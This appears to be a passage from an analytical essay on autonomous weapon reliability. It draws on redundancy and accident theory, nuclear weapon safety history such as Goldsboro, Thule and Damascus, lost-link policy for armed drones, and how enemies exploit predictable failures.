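Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent. That gain was 44 percent of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell to 24 percent when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions to the model made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted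 values, which is a concern for weapons that may meet unusual conditions in battle.

These studies tested language models, and a drone's target recognition may behave differently, but older research on image recognition found a similar pattern. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that the images different networks got wrong overlapped even more than the images different people got wrong. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared possible reasons and found that two different network designs trained on the same images had more errors in common than two copies of one design trained on very different images. For a buyer, separate training data may therefore reduce shared errors more than a second design would.

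### Buying a mixed fleet

Suppose the force replaces its 1,000 identical drones with 500 each of two types. Each type has the same one in 10,000 chance per mission of a shared failure. If the two types have nothing in common, the chance that all 1,000 drones fail falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. If a tenth of the causes of shared failure affect both types, perhaps because they use the same map, the chance falls only to about one in 100,000.

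However, the chance that at least one type fails nearly doubles, to about one in 5,000. This tradeoff is good if 500 working drones can still finish the mission. It is much worse if the failed drones attack friendly troops, because 500 of them may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A mixed fleet is therefore better at protecting a military from losing all its weapons at once than at protecting other people from those weapons.

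To prevent wrong attacks, the two types would have to check each other. For instance, both might have to identify a target before either could fire. This helps only with errors they do not share, and it will also block some correct attacks. The check is likely to be stronger if the types use different training data and different sensors. NORAD used different sensors when it compared satellites with radars.

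Diversifying a fleet is expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N independent versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that AI has made this much cheaper. The cost of testing has not fallen as much. Each drone type needs its own trials, so splitting a fixed budget between two types yields half as much evidence about each.

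A second type also makes the force more complex in Perrow's sense. Mechanics need two sets of parts and procedures, which they can confuse, and the two programs can interact in ways that neither maker tested. Rausand and Lundteigen report that some industries avoid diversity for these reasons, although safety checklists give high credit for it.

Diversity is therefore most worthwhile where one shared error could do the most harm, such as in target recognition. It is less worthwhile for parts like airframes and batteries, unless their failure could ground the whole fleet. Commanders can also limit a shared failure without buying a second type of drone. If they launch 200 drones at a time and wait for results before sending the next group, a fault that appears on the first flight can affect only 200. This slows the attack, and the enemy may use the extra time to move.

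## How extra backups can raise accident risk

A second type of drone is a backup for the first, and backups are one of the main ways engineers make complicated machines dependable. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. In 1956 he proposed sending the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. Because independent parts rarely fail together, aircraft makers can multiply the parts' failure probabilities to support reliability claims they could never confirm in a laboratory.

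A weapon's sensors can miss a real threat or report one that does not exist. Suppose each of three sensors misses 10 percent of real threats and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of harmless objects. The overall error rates depend on how many sensors must agree before the weapon reacts.

| Rule for reacting | Real threats missed | False alarms | False alarms per 10,000 harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|
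| One sensor, no backup | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 3% | 297 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 3 |
| All three | 27% | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

If any one of three sensors can trigger the weapon, it produces nearly three times as many false alarms as it would with one sensor, even though each sensor works as well as before. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but the weapon misses more than a quarter of real threats. Requiring two of the three to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed threats than a single sensor does.

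These figures assume that the sensors give false alarms independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that triggers all three at once, as in the beta-factor model. Under the two-out-of-three rule, false alarms rise from 0.03 to about 0.12 percent. Under the rule that all three must agree, they rise to 0.1 percent, a thousand times the figure in the table.

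### Sagan's warning

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could reduce security. He described three mechanisms: a hidden common cause can make several backups fail together, people may leave a task to others, and people who trust the backups may take more risks.

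He illustrated common causes with aircraft engines, since an extra engine can keep a plane flying but can also explode and destroy it. In Downer's simple version, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing on a flight, one failure in ten is a fatal explosion, and the plane can fly on any single engine. The chance of disaster is then 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used a similar analysis, with far more reliable engines, to conclude that two were safest for its 777.

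Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman also distinguished between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common outside cause. The first kind occurred in 1989, when an engine exploded on a United Airlines DC-10 and the shrapnel cut all three of its hydraulic systems. The second occurred in 1982, when volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean until the plane descended into clearer air. The distinction is useful because a shield between engines can stop shrapnel but not ash.

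Sagan called the second mechanism social shirking. Unlike mechanical backups, people know when a colleague is also checking and may check less carefully. In August 2007 an American B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots believed carried conventional warheads. Sagan wrote in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, that nobody had verified the missiles because everyone assumed someone else would. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, 36 hours passed before anyone in the Air Force noticed.

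Sagan's main example of riskier behavior, which he called overcompensation, was the space shuttle Challenger. A joint in its booster had two rubber seals, the second a backup for the first. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his account of the night before the launch in January 1986. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay because of the cold, then changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle exploded.

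Other explanations of the launch decision stress schedule pressure, or rules and habits that had made known risks seem acceptable. Sagan's account explains why the managers changed their minds, but the other explanations could also be true. For example, managers under pressure to launch would have welcomed a reassuring argument.

### Replies and a simulation

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) objected that there was no public data on the strength of these effects. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a lone guard was 75 percent effective and that each extra guard lowered every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the chance of stopping it peaks at 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The chance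 then peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and declines gradually as more are added.

Bunn also gave reasons a larger force might make each guard more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while those who expect to win are more likely to fight. A large force can require two people present for any critical task. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers puts the site in serious trouble, but one among 20 may make little difference.

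Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation in which officials keep hiring guards until people feel secure. Hiring backfired when the simulation included hidden common causes, because more guards meant more possible infiltrators and supervisors could not screen a growing force as well. Shirking alone wasted effort without lowering security, but it made infiltration worse by creating a need for more guards. Overcompensation alone did not backfire. Security held up much better when supervision grew along with the force.

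The simulation supports two of the mechanisms only if its assumptions are realistic. For example, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards become 30 percent less effective when a force has 20 percent more of them than it needs, so 12 guards accomplish less than ten working at full effort. Sagan's warning is still sound after this exchange, but the exchange produced no estimate of how often extra backups do more harm than good.

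### Warning lines that shared a relay station

Military planners gave the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, two separate data routes, which Ray describes in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force study. One ran by undersea cable to Newfoundland and then overland through New York, Georgia and Texas. The other bounced radio signals off the lower atmosphere to Baffin Island and continued through Labrador. Both ended in Colorado Springs, where NORAD had its headquarters. The radio route became fully operational on September 15, 1961.

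On the night of November 24, 1961, SAC headquarters in Omaha lost contact with both the radar station at Thule and NORAD. Its officers could believe either that an attack had begun or that several independent lines had failed at once. They ordered bomber crews across the United States to prepare for takeoff. A B-52 circling near Thule then reached the station by radio and reported that it had not been attacked.

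According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the lines between NORAD and SAC all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single AT&T switch and says the company had wrongly assured the government that the circuits were redundant.

The false assurance of a backup also made the silence more alarming. If two independent lines each fail on one night in 1,000, both fail on one night in a million, so losing both is good reason to suspect an attack. If they share a relay station that fails on one night in 1,000, accidents will silence both lines a thousand times as often. SAC's officers would have had less reason to fear a war if they had known they had no real backup.

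### The crash near Thule

The B-52 that ended the 1961 alert was also a backup. Nuclear Information Project's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* explains that SAC kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling above Thule so its crew could watch the base and its radar. On January 21, 1968, fire broke out on a bomber flying this mission with four hydrogen bombs. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the ice about seven miles from the base. *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's* (2026) reports that the conventional explosives in all four bombs detonated, but safety mechanisms prevented a nuclear explosion.

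NORAD had three ways of learning about an attack on Thule: direct radio, messages relayed by the bomber, and a bomb alarm that sent a red signal when it detected a nuclear flash. If the bomber's crash had caused a nuclear explosion, it would have cut both radio links and set off the red signal, just as a Soviet attack would have. Officers would have had little reason to suspect the bomber, since the map of alert flights that the president had approved showed none near Thule. One accident could therefore have made all three channels falsely indicate an attack, including the one meant to check the others.

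How close this came to happening is uncertain. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that the weapons' designers could not then rule out an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives triggering a nuclear one. In the crash, those explosives went off in four bombs without causing a nuclear detonation. The crash is much better evidence that planners had overlooked a connection than that war was narrowly avoided. The day after the crash, SAC ordered nuclear weapons removed from its airborne alert flights.

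The bomb alarm had already proved unreliable. During the November 1965 power failure in the northeastern United States, alarms across the area should have turned yellow to indicate lost contact. Two turned red because of circuit errors, and a federal emergency center went on full alert.

### Two pilots and one identification

On April 14, 1994, two American F-15 fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The lead pilot flew past the helicopters, mistook them for Hinds, a Soviet model that Iraq used, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "tally two," which meant only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as confirmation, the wingman relied on the lead pilot's identification, and each then shot down one helicopter.

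Other safeguards failed too. The helicopter crews had set their IFF transponders to a code meant for a different area, so the fighters' electronic queries did not identify them as friendly. A radar plane crew responsible for tracking aircraft in the zone did not warn the pilots. Scott Snook developed his idea of practical drift from this accident.

The procedure appeared to require agreement between two observers, but only one had made a definite identification. If the wingman had named the helicopter type before hearing the lead pilot's opinion, the lead pilot would have had an independent second judgment. That judgment could still have been wrong, because external fuel tanks made the Black Hawks look more like Hinds.

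### Backups for autonomous weapons

A person who approves each shot is a backup for the targeting software. Suppose the software marks one in 100 friendly vehicles as a target, and a careful approver catches 90 percent of these errors. The force then attacks one friendly vehicle in 1,000. If the approver comes to trust the software, as Patriot crews did, and shirks, catching only half the errors, the rate rises to one in 200. Commanders may then overcompensate by choosing a less cautious setting because they believe human approval makes it safe. If the software now marks two in 100, the force attacks one in 100, the same rate as with the original setting and no approver.

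Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, start from the idea that people's effort as backups depends on how reliable they think the rest of the system is. An approver who has seen the software make 1,000 correct identifications has reason to study the next image less closely. Downer adds that watching a stable system for rare failures is boring and gives people little practice at intervening. But people can improvise when something unexpected happens, as the astronauts did aboard the damaged Apollo 13. An approver can improvise better with information that the software has not already processed, such as unlabeled video.

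Using a second program as the backup avoids the problem of a human monitor getting bored, but the system then needs a component to decide what to do when the two programs disagree. That component can fail as well, and giving it a backup creates the need for yet another component to choose between them. Engineers eventually have to rely on one part that has no backup.

Designers of backup systems must predict how the parts will fail. In 2005 a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, pitched upward because of a faulty motion sensor. The sensor had a backup, but its designers had assumed a failed sensor would always produce zero volts. This one produced a high voltage, which the computer handled incorrectly. A weapon could have a similar weakness if its software switched to a backup radar when the main one stopped sending data, but not when it sent believable false tracks.

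Safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Engineers had added metal plates to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety measure. In 1966 the plates came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Similarly, a program that sends a lost drone home could use the wrong position and steer it, still armed, over a friendly base.

Such a program is worthwhile only if it prevents more accidents than it causes. Suppose a weapon makes one dangerous error in 100,000 encounters, and a safety program would stop 90% of these errors. The program would prevent 0.9 errors per 100,000 encounters, so it must cause fewer than that. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 333,000 encounters without an error caused by the program to be confident that it does. Showing that another layer of protection will help takes more testing when the weapon is already safer. For a weapon that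 was ten times safer, testers would need 3.3 million encounters.

One alternative to adding safeguards is to simplify the system. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* argues that trustworthy nuclear command systems will need to avoid unnecessary complexity and even give up some functions. For a drone, that might mean leaving out the ability to choose a new target after launch instead of adding a program to check each new choice.

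A military that adds a backup can measure its effect. Bunn proposed using mock attacks on nuclear sites to test how the size of a guard force affects its performance. Trainers could similarly insert false targets into a simulator and count how many an approver rejects, then repeat the test with a second approver added. People who know they are being watched will probably check more carefully than usual, so the false targets would have to be rare and scattered through long, otherwise ordinary shifts.

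## The demand that weapons always work and never go off by mistake

A safeguard that keeps a drone from attacking by mistake can also keep it from attacking when its commander wants it to. Nuclear forces faced the same problem during the Cold War. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma, because leaders demand that a nuclear weapon always work when they order its use and never work otherwise.

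In the passage Milan quotes, Sagan added that "always" included being able to attack after a devastating Soviet strike, and that "never" covered unauthorized use as well as accidents.

Some measures help ensure that a weapon can be used, such as keeping bombers loaded or letting local commanders fire if they lose contact with the president. Others help prevent its use, such as locks and separate storage. The Nation's *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety* observes that engineers can easily meet either demand alone, but that meeting both is extraordinarily difficult. Suppose a bomb explodes on command 98 times in 100, and engineers add a safety switch that lets the order through 99 times in 100. The bomb now works about 97 times in 100. In one actual case, a safety device for the warheads of submarine-launched Polaris missiles left them unable to explode.

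### Locks for nuclear weapons

Before the late 1950s, crews kept a bomb's nuclear material separate until shortly before use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons contained the material permanently. They were quicker to use and needed less maintenance, but only switches and other devices prevented an accidental nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) reports that a briefing officer told President Eisenhower in 1958 that the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero." A study the next year by Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described safety as a matter of "playing percentages."

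Several safeguards protect against misuse by people, but not against electrical faults. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, it takes two codes, entered at about the same time, so that nobody can arm the weapon alone. Similarly, the two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to be present during maintenance and handling, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong.

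Environmental sensing devices check whether the weapon is in flight. A missile warhead might stay unarmed until it senses the acceleration of a launch, for example, and a bomb until it senses the right air pressure. This protects a warhead that someone drops in a workshop, but not a bomb that falls out of a damaged aircraft. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that an accidental drop from an aircraft creates essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one.

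Sandia's engineers began developing a better answer in the late 1960s. They enclosed the parts needed for a nuclear explosion in a barrier that blocks electricity. A switch called a strong link lets current through only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses. The pattern is not stored in the weapon, so a person has to supply it, and lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position.

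A fierce fire could still destroy the barrier and the strong link. The weapon therefore also has a weak link, a part it needs to explode, which fails at a lower temperature than the barrier. A fire therefore disables the weapon before it destroys the barrier.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* limits the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident to one in a million if nobody has sent the signals that enable the weapon. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about three million crash tests without an explosion to show that a weapon meets this limit, and each test could destroy a weapon. They instead rely on predictable physical properties, such as melting points, and, like aircraft makers, multiply the failure rates of independent safeguards. Weaver cautions in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

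### Goldsboro and Damascus

On January 24, 1961, before strong links existed, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. Each bomb had safety pins that the crew could pull out from the cockpit with cords. According to a Sandia review quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013), the twisting aircraft pulled out one bomb's pin, which armed a generator. As the bomb fell, the generator supplied power, the pressure switches closed, the parachute opened and a timer ran. The bomb sent a firing signal when it hit the ground, but one switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and stopped the signal.

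The cords that made the bomb easier to arm on purpose also helped to arm it by accident in the crash. The sensing devices worked correctly, but they could not detect whether anyone had meant to drop the bomb.

How close this came to a nuclear explosion depends on how reliable the last switch was. A Sandia film mentions some 30 other occasions on which switches of this type had operated by accident, but nobody can calculate a probability from that figure without knowing how many flights it covers. The other bomb gives more reason for concern. Its parachute did not open, and the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the electrical contacts, so the switch could not pass a signal. Weak links were later designed to fail in an accident and disable the weapon in a similar way.

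The accident near Damascus, Arkansas, began on September 18, 1980, with routine work on a Titan II missile, which the Air Force kept fueled so that it could launch at short notice. A repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced and pierced a fuel tank. The Air Force had required a different wrench, but the team did not have it at hand and was behind schedule. According to Sagan's account in The American Scholar, commanders at SAC headquarters overruled a local plan to open the silo and let the vapor out. They feared that an explosion would throw the warhead out of the open silo.

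More than eight hours after the leak began, two mechanics went in to look for a way to stop it. One of them, David Livingston, switched on a fan, and a spark ignited the vapor. The explosion killed him and threw the nine-megaton warhead about 200 yards from the silo, although the hatch was closed. The warhead's conventional explosives did not go off, and the final arming steps had not begun.

Damascus was therefore further from a nuclear explosion than Goldsboro, where the bomb had completed almost all of its arming sequence. But the outcome does not prove that the warhead was safe. In the mid-1970s, Sandia had listed the B53, a bomb with a closely related design, among four weapons whose risk of accidental nuclear detonation needed urgent attention.

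### Why safer designs took decades

Military officials often resisted changes that might make weapons less ready for use. When Sandia proposed environmental sensing devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that an extra switch would reduce reliability. Sandia's staff called the devices "goofproofers," and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel, according to a history by former Sandia official William Stevens that the National Security Archive obtained.

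In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, warned that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed safety changes or retirement. His staff showed officials a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. Some were furious and took it as an attack on how they managed the stockpile. Stevens wrote that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions." By 1990, only half of American nuclear weapons had the new design, which engineers had first recommended more than 20 years earlier. That year Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned one type of short-range missile from bombers on peacetime alert, but only after a senator took up the matter and *The Washington Post* exposed it.

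The officers were right to worry about reliability, as the useless Polaris warheads showed, and cost was a real obstacle. A weaker argument was that no weapon had ever caused a nuclear explosion by accident. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. By the 3/n rule, that record rules out only a risk above roughly 9 percent per accident, which is 90,000 times the official limit. It is even weaker evidence about sealed-pit weapons, since many of the early accidents involved bombs without their nuclear material in place.

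Wellerstein (2014), in *Accidents and the bomb*, offers an explanation that does not require bad faith. Officers received data showing the weapons were safe but did not know how uncertain the data was, while the engineers who studied the circuits did. The Air Force also stopped telling Sandia about every accident, so the two groups had different information.

### When a drone loses contact

Jamming creates a similar dilemma for an armed drone. If an enemy cuts its radio link, the drone can keep attacking without supervision, which risks an unintended engagement. If it stops attacking, the enemy can disable it with a jammer.

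American policy has addressed parts of this problem. In 2012 the Department of Defense required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle that loses contact may attack only targets an authorized person has already selected. Its revised directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), also covers weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or request further instructions from an operator. But the directive does not require a fully autonomous weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the policy does not require a human "in the loop."

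One compromise is to have a person choose the target before the link fails. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a drone that can finish an attack if the signal degrades after an operator has flown it close to the target. The drone may still miss or hit a bystander, but a person chose the target. If jamming begins before the operator can make that choice, the mission may fail. The American Jackal is meant for such conditions. Army Recognition's *U.S. reveals Jackal missile as an autonomous strike weapon* reports that it combines automated target recognition with navigation that resists jamming.

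The best response to a lost link depends on what the weapon is attacking and whether anyone can undo a mistake. The defaults in the table are judgments, and local conditions could change them.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Cost of a wrong attack | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a warship, in war | Perhaps the ship and its crew | A friendly or civilian aircraft | Continue if the airspace is clear of other aircraft |
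| Radar in an open desert, in war | The radar keeps working | Another radar, perhaps a friendly one | Continue within a small area for a short time |
| Truck near a town, in war | The truck may escape | Dead civilians | Stop |
| Foreign warship in a tense standoff | A missed chance to strike first | Possibly a war | Stop |
| Enemy radio that the drone is jamming | The enemy can communicate | Usually a brief loss of someone else's signal | Continue |

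If a drone's software picks a proper target in 98 attacks out of 100, continuing without contact is worthwhile, on average, only if a wrong attack does less than 49 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A commander cannot calculate these values precisely, but they vary between missions, so one setting will not suit them all. During a war, letting an enemy launcher escape may lead to deaths within minutes. In a crisis that has not become a war, holding fire usually does much less harm, and a wrong attack could start the fighting.

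Nuclear commanders faced a related choice about how much authority to delegate in advance. Arceneaux, a political scientist, argues that states endanger stability if they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis. A force that programs its drones to keep attacking after they lose contact also delegates a decision before anyone knows the circumstances. It can limit the danger by leaving that setting off until fighting has begun.

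Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues for levels of authority between full and none. A drone that loses its link might still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return home, but lose permission to fire. Or it might keep permission to attack some types of target if several onboard sensors agree. He proposes that a drone lose permission at once when its information degrades, but regain it only after the information has stayed good for some time or an operator has approved. Otherwise a link that returns for a second could restore full authority.

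One objection is that an enemy will keep jamming. Oktenli replies that leaving a drone's authority unchanged does not defeat the jamming and only allows the drone to attack on worse information. That is a good argument for limited permissions, but the dilemma remains, because an enemy whose launcher belongs to a restricted category still gains protection by jamming, and commanders will be under pressure to move that category to the permitted list.

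Stopping an attack can also be dangerous. The Lieber Institute's *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* describes a hypothetical case in which a state jams the satellite navigation of drones sent to attack its military headquarters, and one veers into an apartment building, killing civilians. A drone that breaks off an attack therefore needs a way to make its warhead harmless and a safe place to land or crash.

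### What a lock cannot check

Strong links work because engineers choose a signal that an accident is unlikely to reproduce. But they can't choose what an enemy truck looks like, and a civilian truck may look almost the same. A code lock on a drone can ensure that only an authorized crew launches it, but once the crew has entered the code, the drone can still mistake a bus for a rocket launcher.

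The "never" condition for a nuclear weapon mainly concerns what happens before an authorized order. An autonomous weapon must also avoid attacking the wrong objects after the order, so it has to recognize targets correctly in places its designers may never have seen. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy to an airborne mine because it responds to anything that matches the characteristics its sensors can detect. A radar signal is more distinctive than the shape of a truck, but the Harpy cannot use it to identify who is standing beside the radar.

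IFF comes closest to a strong link for targets, because nothing is likely to imitate its coded reply by chance, but civilians on the ground do not carry the transponders that send that reply. Timers and limits on a weapon's search area can reduce the number of things it might wrongly attack, but they do not improve its ability to recognize targets.

Nuclear command also depended on recognizing an attack correctly. Locks on the missiles would not have prevented a war if a president had believed a false warning and given a valid order. But people had to recognize an attack before anyone unlocked the weapons, and they could compare satellite data with radar data. An autonomous weapon may have to recognize its target alone, within seconds, and many times in one day.

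### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear weapons sit unused for decades, and a single accidental explosion could kill huge numbers of people. Armies use conventional weapons constantly and accept some errors. If a force made 1,000 autonomous attacks a month and one in 1,000 hit the wrong target, it would average 12 such errors a year. Commanders might accept that rate if their other weapons did worse, but no government could accept 12 accidental nuclear explosions a year.

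Even for nuclear weapons, "never" has meant a low probability, not zero. Weaver describes an early Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. For atomic bombs, which are less powerful than hydrogen bombs, the study recommended a maximum risk of one in 125 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one explosion in 40 years would be about 27 percent. The limits adopted in 1968 were far stricter, so the tolerable level of risk is partly a political choice and can change.

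Frequent use makes conventional weapons easier to improve, because a military can count the mistaken attacks it discovers and correct their causes. It also makes failures to fire when needed more visible. A military may never discover that a nuclear bomb is a dud, but if a drone's limits stop it from firing at a real launcher, soldiers may die the same day, which gives their commanders an immediate reason to loosen those limits.

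The nuclear comparison is strongest before a war begins. Commanders of a drone patrolling a tense border may want it to make no attacks until they order otherwise, and a lock can enforce that. They could keep its weapons behind a strong link and send the unlocking signal only after deciding to fight. An enemy that struck first could jam the signal, leaving the weapons locked when they were needed. The commanders would have to decide whether that risk was worse than having an armed drone that could start a war by itself.

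## What an enemy adds to accident theory

A drone that stops attacking when it loses its radio link gives an enemy a reason to jam the link. An enemy looks for ways to make a weapon fail and can keep trying until one works. A nuclear plant rarely has this problem, because its owners, operators and regulators all want it to run safely, and most of its faults occur by chance. Scharre considers this the crucial difference between military systems and the plants, airliners and spacecraft that accident researchers usually study.

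### Perrow on deliberate attack

Perrow wrote about attackers in his later work, though mainly as a threat to civilian infrastructure. In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), he divided disasters into natural, industrial and deliberate ones and recommended making the targets smaller to protect against all three. For example, a railroad tank car can hold 90 tons of chlorine, enough to endanger up to seven million people. The danger is the same whether a tornado, a crash or a bomb releases the gas.

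Perrow thought that Americans exaggerated the terrorist threat, and he would have recommended the same changes even if it had disappeared. *Risky business*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology, agrees that most precautions against natural and industrial disasters also limit the harm from an attack, but makes an exception for cases such as a terrorist with a nuclear weapon.

In *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, Perrow (2011) cited an estimate that 70 percent of cybersecurity incidents were inadvertent. He wrote that those incidents happen at random, while a "strategic adversary" can choose a target. He proposed modular software, in which separate parts connect only at a few defined points. An error in one module is then less likely to spread, and an intruder who gets into one cannot easily reach the rest.

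Perrow supported this with research showing that a change to one part of an open-source program usually affected fewer other parts than in comparable proprietary software. The research did not examine attacks, so he inferred the security benefit himself.

Perrow's advice applies fairly well to weapons. A drone with two missiles can do less harm than one with six, whether a software fault or an intruder misdirects it. But he considered attackers less of a danger than storms and industrial accidents. That may be right for a chemical plant in peacetime, but in a war the enemy may attack every day.

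### How an enemy can cause a failure

An enemy can deceive a weapon's sensors without having access to the weapon. Armies have long used camouflage and decoys, and image-recognition software has weaknesses that human eyes do not. Feldman and colleagues describe an experiment in which a person fooled such software by wearing a printed picture. They warn that someone who learns how a program fails can make it raise many false alarms about harmless objects while missing dangerous ones.

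An enemy can also send false data, such as a satellite navigation signal that gives the wrong position. Accidental errors often look odd, like the random numbers in NORAD's false warnings of June 1980. An enemy would try to send numbers that made sense and agreed with one another.

Intrusion means getting into the software itself, which the Army feared in its 2025 memo on NGC2. An intruder might alter a target list and leave everything else working, so that nobody notices before a battle. Such an intrusion can be very difficult. Perrow noted that an attack like Stuxnet, the worm that infected Iran's uranium centrifuges through a flaw in Windows, took extraordinary resources and still hit a single target.

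Some weapons are vulnerable simply because their behavior is predictable. If drones always chase the nearest vehicle, an enemy can use a cheap truck to lead them away from a valuable one. Scharre calls this behavioral hacking. It is hard to prevent because commanders also need to predict what their weapons will do. A drone that behaved unpredictably would be harder to exploit but more dangerous to everyone near it.

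An enemy can also attack so fast that people stop checking targets. Suppose 30 drones approach a base over five minutes, and the crew needs 20 seconds to identify each one. The crew can check only 15, so the commander must either leave the rest alone or let the defenses fire automatically when friendly aircraft are most likely to be taking off. Feldman and colleagues expect such pressure to reduce people's role over time, first to supervising the weapon and finally to holding a "killswitch." They compare this to a fistfight, in which a fighter can study an opponent beforehand but must rely on trained reflexes once the fight starts.

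### Why a low failure rate stops being reassuring

In ordinary use, engineers can estimate a weapon's risk by multiplying the probability of each dangerous condition (p) by the harm it would cause (h) and adding the results:

risk = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + ...

A very rare condition adds little to this total unless an enemy can create it on purpose. The table gives invented figures for a drone with three faults, each of which makes it attack friendly vehicles.

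| Condition that triggers the fault | Chance per mission by accident | Vehicles attacked | Average harm per mission by accident | Chance that an enemy's attempt creates it | Average harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun behind a vehicle | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | None | 0 |
| A particular false radar echo | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.00002 | 50% | 1 |
| A large position error | 1 in 1 million | 6 | 0.000006 | 20% | 1.2 |

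Without an enemy, the drones attack about one friendly vehicle per 1,000 missions, and low sun accounts for 97 percent of the harm, so engineers would sensibly fix that fault first. But an enemy can't move the sun, so that repair wouldn't help against a deliberate attack. An enemy would choose the position error, and each attempt would do over 1,000 times as much harm, on average, as an ordinary mission. If engineers then fixed the position error, the enemy could switch to the radar echo and do only a sixth less harm.

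Against a well-informed enemy, the risk therefore depends less on the sum than on the worst condition the enemy can create. Three million trials without the position error might show that it is extremely rare in ordinary use, but they would not limit how often an enemy could cause it, and an enemy has a strong reason to make real use different from the tests.

An enemy can also deliberately make several failures coincide, whereas in Perrow's accidents small failures combine by chance. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 uses, for unrelated reasons, all three fail together once in a million uses. An enemy who disables two of them raises that risk to one in 100 for as long as the attack lasts.

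The enemy still has to find the weakness. Finding a condition that occurs once in a million trials would take a million random attempts on average, so an enemy needs a shortcut. One is to study the software. Feldman and colleagues point out that anyone can download a public image-recognition model and search it for errors that weapons built on it may share. Another shortcut is to examine a captured or crashed weapon, as Ukrainian investigators did with Russian Molniya drones.

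Exploiting a weakness in a weapon also tends to reveal it, so an enemy may save a good one for an important battle. Even a long record of safe use in wartime therefore does not show that the weapon has no such weakness.

### Two opposing forces as one system

When two autonomous forces meet, each becomes part of the other's surroundings, and together they form a system that nobody designed. Each side can test its own half but has to guess how the other half will behave.

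Two countries might use drones to patrol opposite sides of a border. Country A's drones approach any foreign drone and track it with a targeting radar, but never fire first. Country B's drones keep their distance and leave their targeting radars off, but fire if a foreign drone's targeting radar locks on to them. Each design passes a test against copies of itself, because A's drones track one another without firing and B's never switch on their targeting radars. When the two meet at the border, A's drone locks its radar on to B's drone, and B's drone fires. No part has failed, and each country can honestly say that its drones only defend themselves.

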